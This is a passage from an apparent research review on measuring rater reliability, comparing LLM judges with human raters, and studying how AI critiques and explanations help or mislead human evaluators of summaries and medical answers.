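Adjudicators who see only disputed cases can also appear less reliable than they are. The clearest example is Cecil and Freedman's study of medical chatbot answers. They divided each answer into sections, usually a paragraph or list item. The initial raters had an alpha of 0.15 on whether a section contained an error.

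Medical reviewers then received 834 sections. The initial raters had disagreed about 402 of them, and only GPT-5 had reported an error in another 389. The reviewers confirmed errors in 692 of the 834.

Two medical reviewers saw the same section in 114 cases. They both found an error in 90, both found none in 2, and disagreed about 22. Since 89% of all their verdicts were "error", chance agreement was almost as high as their raw agreement of 81%:

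chance agreement = 0.886² + 0.114² ≈ 0.80

Their alpha was therefore only 0.05. Suppose the same reviewers had also seen 114 sections that nobody suspected, and had passed all of them. Their raw agreement would be 90% and their kappa about 0.80, even though they would still disagree about the same 22 sections.

The initial raters' alpha was low for the opposite reason. Both raters in a pair passed the section 82% of the time, and both reported an error only 2% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the alphas of 0.15 and 0.05 which group was more reliable.

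The disagreement still matters despite how the sections were chosen. Among the 114 pairs, at least one reviewer found no error in 24 sections, and in 22 of these the other reviewer found one. One medical reviewer's decision to clear a disputed section is therefore weak evidence of what another would decide.

### LLM judges compared with human raters

GPT-5 found far more of the confirmed errors than a typical initial rater. The table gives the share of confirmed errors that each found and the share of their reported errors that the reviewers upheld.

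| | Errors found: medical reviewers | Errors found: fact-checkers | Reports upheld: medical reviewers | Reports upheld: fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One initial rater | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

This comparison favours GPT-5, because its reports helped to decide which sections the reviewers saw. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran GPT-5 again, along with Gemini 3.5 Flash, without sending the new reports to reviewers. GPT-5 found a median of 67% of the errors that medical reviewers confirmed, and Gemini found 59%, which was still much better than one person did.

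The initial raters with medical expertise found 12% of these errors, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The groups rated different sections, so this does not show that medical knowledge makes people worse at the task. But the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on what they already knew, and having to look things up may have mattered more than knowledge of the field.

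The choice of reference labels can greatly change how well an LLM judge appears to perform. If errors had counted only when all the initial raters agreed on them, there would have been six. GPT-5 reported five of these, but only 2% of all its reports would have counted as correct, compared with 90% after medical review.

Nahum and colleagues compared their models with Mechanical Turk workers, who had little screening and no special training. Three workers judged each of 400 examples, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.07. Even when all three called an example faithful, both the original and the corrected label were "unfaithful" 37.9% of the time. GPT-4's answers to four differently worded prompts were much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.71, but they all came from one model, which could repeat the same mistake four times.

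Some models judge factual accuracy poorly. In their work on averaging bias, Zhang and colleagues had an annotator label 492 sentences from randomly chosen summaries without seeing the models' judgements. The best of their five models disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst on as many as 29%. If only one sentence in twenty contains an error, a model that misjudges 10% of sentences can easily flag more accurate sentences than inaccurate ones.

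### AI critiques of summaries

LLM judges can also help people while they rate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters at OpenAI to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Each summary covered one topic from a longer text, such as a story's setting. Some raters worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by a model, with any duplicates removed. They could use a critique as it was, edit it or ignore it.

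Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately made hard to notice. Raters found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The people who had written the misleading summaries then judged whether each critique was valid. The share of valid critiques was almost the same with help (71%) as without it (73%), which may suggest that the help caused no extra mistakes. But assisted raters submitted more critiques overall. The number of invalid critiques can be calculated from the number of valid ones:

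with help = 0.96 ÷ 0.71 − 0.96 ≈ 0.39 per summary

without help = 0.62 ÷ 0.73 − 0.62 ≈ 0.23 per summary

The model's critiques led raters to submit about 0.34 more valid critiques and 0.16 more invalid ones per summary. That may be worthwhile if someone reviews the critiques afterwards, but it is less so if a single critique is enough to fail a summary.

Most of the model's critiques concerned missing content, which isn't a faithfulness error. Raters also reported more inaccuracies with the model's help, but the increase was modest, so the overall figures probably overstate how much the critiques would help someone checking only accuracy. The model was also much weaker than current ones, and had learned to write critiques from the same group of raters.

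### The persuasive effect of AI explanations

Raters in *STORYSUMM* caught more unfaithful summaries when GPT-4 listed possible errors for them, but they also accepted some of its mistaken objections. The same could have happened to Cecil and Freedman's medical reviewers when they read comments on the sections they had just judged. About half of the comments came from GPT-5.

The reviewers first answered "no error" in 22% of their judgements, but changed more than a third of these to "error" after reading the comments. In another 12%, they first said they could not decide without doing research, and they changed almost all of these to "error" too. In total, about 20% of all judgements changed to "error" after the reviewers read the comments, which is nearly a quarter of their error verdicts.

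These changes don't prove that the comments persuaded anyone, because the survey told reviewers to assume the comments were correct before asking how they would judge the section. A reviewer could follow that instruction while doubting the comment, and the study would still count the section as containing an error. Reviewers could also go back and change their first answers, so some of the errors they seemed to find alone may have come from the comments.

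The fact-checkers, who had to find evidence for or against each section, confirmed errors in 596 sections, while the medical reviewers confirmed errors in 692. Cecil and Freedman suggest that comments may have influenced the medical reviewers more than the fact-checkers. The medical reviewers may also have recognized problems that were hard to check online.

How people react to AI suggestions depends partly on what they think of AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI system had already filled in. Those with favourable views of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, while those with negative views changed more correct labels but were more accurate overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, a randomized one with 2,784 participants, in which people were also less likely to correct a wrong suggestion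 when doing so took extra effort.

Effort could bias judgements of summaries in the opposite direction. A rater may have to search the whole source to reject an AI system's claim that something in the summary is missing from it, but can accept the claim with one click. A tired rater might therefore accept false alarms from a system that reports errors, but let real errors through if the system has marked the summary as faithful.

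### How to separate help from persuasion

An experiment could measure both effects if the researchers knew where the errors were and controlled what the AI suggested. They would start with faithful summaries, plant errors in half of them, and randomly decide which suggestion each rater sees.

| Suggestion | Summary with a planted error | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | How many errors raters catch alone | How many false alarms they raise alone |
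| Correct report of the error | How much the suggestion helps | – |
| False report with a plausible reason | Whether it distracts raters from the real error | How often it persuades them of an error that isn't there |

The false reports would need to sound as confident and detailed as the correct ones. Some raters could see only the suspicious phrase, without the explanation. Comparing them with raters who see both would show whether the explanation is persuasive or the AI system has only drawn raters' attention to the phrase.

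Both effects matter because which one is larger depends on how common errors are. Suppose raters working alone catch 50% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly reject 10% of faithful ones. The AI system reports an error in 80% of unfaithful summaries and 20% of faithful ones. A correct suggestion raises the catch rate to 90%, and a false one raises the rate of wrong rejections to 40%.

| Per 100 summaries | Misses | False alarms | Total mistakes |
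|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unfaithful, no help | 10.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| 20 unfaithful, AI help | 3.6 | 12.8 | 16.4 |
| 5 unfaithful, no help | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 unfaithful, AI help | 0.9 | 15.2 | 16.1 |

The same system reduces total mistakes when 20% of summaries are unfaithful, but increases them when only 5% are. A team that cares much more about misses than false alarms might still want to use the system in both cases.

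Planted errors may differ from real ones, so the researchers would also need to recheck real summaries. In this recheck, the adjudicators should not see the original label or the models' verdicts and reasons, and the researchers should mix the disputed summaries with undisputed ones. A second group could judge the same summaries with the models' reasons visible. If Atasoy and colleagues had done this with their 141 disputed cases, the difference between the groups would have shown how much the reasons influenced the new labels.

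Some recent experiments include parts of this design. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved their estimate across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting 29 wrong judgements and overturning 38 correct ones. Recording the first answers lets researchers count both effects, but the balance between them depends on how often the advice was wrong. The experts may also have resisted the advice more than raters who see it from the start, because they had already committed to an answer.

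A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), had crowd workers judge whether sentences written by an AI model were true. Some worked alone, while others received one of ten kinds of help from an AI assistant that had searched the web. The researchers compared the answers with labels from more careful human raters, focusing on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. The assistant judged 60.5% of these correctly, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided workers.

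Workers relied too heavily on the assistant when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Seeing only search results and quotations made them more accurate where the assistant was right and no less accurate where it was wrong. Combining the verdicts of workers who had this evidence on the 280 difficult sentences with the assistant's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. The same combination with unaided workers reached 89.3%, and the assistant alone reached 87.7%.

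The wrong suggestions in this experiment were the assistant's own mistakes on difficult sentences, so the results may not apply to a convincing false objection to a simple sentence. Workers also checked the sentences on the web, not against a source text. For a summary, the equivalent would be highlighting the relevant source passages, as Krishna and colleagues did.

As the workers became better at the task, the quotations and search results stopped improving their accuracy, and help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. Researchers who test each rater only once could therefore recommend a form of help that later makes raters less accurate.
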